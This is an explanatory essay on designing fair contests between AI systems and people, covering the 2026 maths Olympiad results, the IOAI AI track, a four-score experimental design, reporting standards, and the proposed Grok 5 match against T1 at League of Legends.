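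*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that RedNote's model dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42. Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. In The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, RedNote stressed that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's "official judging process".

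Official grading removes one of the main doubts about the 2025 results. But the models' deadline may not have matched the students' 4.5 hours, and the reported conditions don't limit computing power or the number of attempts. These gaps make it hard to compare the models with the students, though they probably don't explain the perfect scores. Deedy Das, an investor, informally tested four other leading models on the same problems and reported that all four got full marks. This makes it less likely that the official results depended on one company's special setup. With so many perfect scores, the contest can no longer show which model is best.

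The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) went further by publishing detailed rules for a separate AI track before its August 2026 contest. According to IOAI's *AI Model Track*, each system would have two six-hour sessions of three tasks each, and people could only start it. IOAI (2026) states that a jury checks how each system produced its answers, and that only the organizers may announce comparisons with people. The last rule is especially useful because it stops a company from choosing the comparison that makes its model look best.

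Companies still run their systems on their own hardware, so the rules don't equalize computing power. The jury can also rely on information that companies disclose confidentially, which outsiders can't check. IOAI ranks models that the public can't use but gives them no awards and publishes only their percentiles. This protects companies that want to enter an unreleased model but gives readers less to examine.

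### Testing both sides with and without the advantage

Clear conditions tell people what a result means, but they don't show how much a disputed advantage contributed to it. To find out, an experimenter can test the machine and the people both with and without the advantage, which gives four scores. Let M be the machine's score and H the human score. When critics complain that only the machine had the advantage, the headline lead is M(with) − H(without). Adding and subtracting M(without) splits this lead into two parts:

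M(with) − H(without) = [M(without) − H(without)] + [M(with) − M(without)]

The first bracket is the lead on equal terms, and the second is the effect of the advantage on the machine. The equation needs only three scores, but the fourth can change the verdict. Here are invented results from two law exams in which the disputed advantage is a searchable library of cases:

| | Without library | With library | Gain |
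| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam A, machine | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| Exam A, lawyers | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Exam B, machine | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| Exam B, lawyers | 60 | 80 | 20 |

On exam A, the machine's headline lead is 90 − 60 = 30 points. Without the library, the machine would lead by 10, so the library adds the other 20. If the lawyers had the library too, the machine would still lead by 15.

On exam B, the machine's headline lead is 75 − 60 = 15 points, which falls to 10 when neither side has the library. When both sides have it, the lawyers win by 5 points, because it helps them much more than it helps the machine. The machine had probably already learned most of what was in the library, while the lawyers had to look it up. A developer who never tested the lawyers with the library could truthfully say that it made little difference to the machine, but wouldn't know how much it helped the lawyers.

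Each side therefore leads in one of the equal-terms comparisons on Exam B. A law firm should compare the scores achieved with library access, because its lawyers have a library at work.

Researchers rarely collect all four scores. Google's study of diagnosis, for example, tested doctors with and without a search engine but reported its model's score only without one. The model led the doctors by 25.5 points when neither could search and by 14.7 points when only the doctors could.

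The design takes more work than a single comparison. People can't answer the same questions twice, so the experimenter has to divide people and questions between the conditions at random. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error is about 2.8 points for a lead and 4 points for the difference between the machine's gain and the human gain. Estimating that difference as precisely as the lead takes about twice as much data.

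When several advantages are disputed, they need to be tested in combination, because removing two advantages one at a time can make both look unimportant, as in the key-finding game. Two advantages give four combinations for each side, or eight in all, and three give sixteen in all. An experimenter who can't run them all should at least test the machine with every disputed advantage removed at once.

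In games like StarCraft, the two sides affect each other's results, so the four tests become four kinds of match, with the advantage given to the machine, the person, both or neither. Scores near the maximum also make an aid's benefit hard to measure. If a model gets 41 out of 42 without an aid, the aid can add at most one point, however useful it would be on harder problems.

### What the four tests can't settle

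Researchers can't always give humans and AI the same conditions. OpenAI Five received roughly 16,000 numbers several times a second, more than any person could read. Researchers could instead show players every enemy's health and items, but this would be a different aid, and a bad display might distract the players. Researchers also can't remove some human abilities. For ARC-AGI-3, they can't test how people would do if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

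Another problem is that a program trained with a full view of the map may play badly when it has to use a camera. The drop in its score would show that it relied on the full view, but not that it couldn't have learned to play well without one. Retraining the program to use a camera, as DeepMind did, avoids this problem but tests a different program from the one whose win people disputed.

People need practice with new tools too. A doctor who first sees an AI system on the day of the experiment may gain little from it, and the result will underestimate what a doctor trained to use it could do. A good study would give both sides time to adapt and report how much time each had.

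### Expert players, blind matches and unseen tasks

Organizers can ask expert players which limits would make a match fair, since experts know what is physically hard and which tricks would ruin a game. DeepMind consulted a professional and the game's maker before AlphaStar's first matches, but the limits still failed to make them fair because the experts' experience was with human players. Organizers should therefore show the experts recordings of the machine playing under the proposed limits and let them revise the limits before the match that counts. Some of these experts should ideally have no connection to the developer.

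In blind matches, such as AlphaStar's anonymous games, people don't play differently on account of facing a machine, because they don't know they are. But these matches don't test how well the machine does against opponents who have prepared for it. A developer could hold a blind series first, then an open one after the opponents had studied the recordings. Blind grading has fewer drawbacks. The IMO's graders could mark typed proofs by students and models without knowing which were which, though a model's style might reveal its proofs.

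Unseen tasks are the best protection against copied answers. The IMO has new problems every year, but solutions soon appear online, so a model tested a week later might find them if it has internet access. New problems don't prevent heavy practice on similar ones, though IMO students practise this way too.

Publishing results under several conditions, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses, lets readers choose the result that fits their question, but it also lets a company advertise only its highest one. Organizers can reduce this problem by announcing beforehand which result is the main one and forbidding entrants to quote the others without it.

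### Reporting standards

Readers can judge the conditions only if developers describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has a checklist that would also suit contests with people. A developer should report:

- the exact version of the model and how the testers got it to perform well;
- the average and best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty;
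- results from ablations or other test conditions;
- how the testers recruited the people in the human baseline and got them to perform well;
- what results would show that the model has, or lacks, the capability in question;
- what would prove the conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance.

The last two items are the most helpful for disputes about moving goalposts, because they commit a developer to an interpretation. But the standard only requires developers to state whether they registered the conditions in advance, so one who didn't can comply by admitting it. STREAM also doesn't require a score for humans using the machine's aids, the score that changed the verdict on exam B. And it covers the quality of reports rather than tests, so a developer can describe an unfair comparison in full and still meet every requirement.

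In *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020), Vanessa Volz and Boris Naujoks proposed guidelines for reporting the performance of game-playing programs. They wanted reports to include enough experimental detail to allow unbiased comparisons between AI methods and to show what kinds of challenge different games pose. They mainly wanted to compare programs with one another, whereas under STREAM, reports should include a human baseline or explain why there isn't one. A report on a match between a person and a program needs both kinds of information.

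### Grok against T1

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match between Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI, and the best human team at League of Legends, a game much like Dota 2. *TLoL* (2025) reproduces his two conditions. Grok would have to watch the screen through a camera, seeing no more than a person with 20/20 vision could, and its "reaction latency and click rate" could be no faster than a human's.

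The South Korean team T1, which had won the last three world championships, replied, "We are ready. Are you?" A co-founder of Riot Games, the game's maker, answered, "let's discuss", according to GameRevolution. Many people expected T1 to win, and the former professional Doublelift promised to shave his head if he ever lost to Grok, Sheep Esports reported.

No report of the match had appeared by early December 2026. Financial News' *Faker, Let’s Compete* (2025) reported that xAI expected to launch Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but Musk was still describing it as a future model in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

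Musk's conditions were better than those for many earlier matches, because he announced them in advance and they covered both what Grok sees and how fast it acts. Limiting Grok to a camera would rule out the lists of data that OpenAI Five received. But the wording still leaves a lot of room for dispute.

People with 20/20 vision see sharply only across about two degrees at the centre of their gaze, which is a patch roughly 2 centimetres wide on a monitor 60 centimetres away. A camera can be equally sharp across the whole screen, so Grok could watch a fight and read the small map in the corner at the same time. It is unclear whether this would count as seeing more than a person does.

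"No faster than human" could refer to an average person, a professional or the fastest human ever measured. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) took it to mean average human ability, while *LoL World Champs T1 Take Up Elon Musk Offer of Match* wrote of "typical human limits". An average person could not match T1's speed. If the limit is the fastest human reaction, Grok could react that fast every time, which no person can do.

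A cap on clicks has the same weakness as the cap on AlphaStar, because it limits how often Grok acts but not how well it aims. It may not cover all of Grok's actions, since players use most of their characters' abilities by pressing keys. The conditions also don't require Grok to move a physical mouse.

A League of Legends team has five players, and Musk didn't specify whether one Grok would control all five characters. TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok* presumed that there would be five computers and five cameras. Even then, five copies of Grok might share everything they saw without having to talk. The conditions also don't specify how many games the sides would play, which characters they could choose, or whether T1 could study Grok's earlier games.

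A betting market on the match left out even Musk's two conditions. Despite its title, Struct's *Will T1 beat Grok AI in 2026* describes a market that pays out on "Yes" if Grok defeats T1 in any exhibition or competitive match that year. A win would count even if Grok read data directly from the game. The market also settles as "No" if the match never takes place, so a "No" result wouldn't show that T1 is better.

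Most of these gaps would be easy to close. Five copies of Grok could each use one camera, one mouse and one keyboard, and communicate only by voice. The organizers could measure how quickly and accurately T1's players respond in real games, then make Grok's reactions and aim vary in the same way. T1 could receive recordings of Grok's practice games before the two teams play a best-of-five series under normal tournament rules.

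The rules would still need to cover practice. Musk said that Grok 5 was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. If the match is meant to test that ability, the rules have to limit how much League of Legends Grok plays beforehand and bar xAI from training it specially for the game. If the aim is only to find out who plays better, Grok can practise as much as xAI likes.
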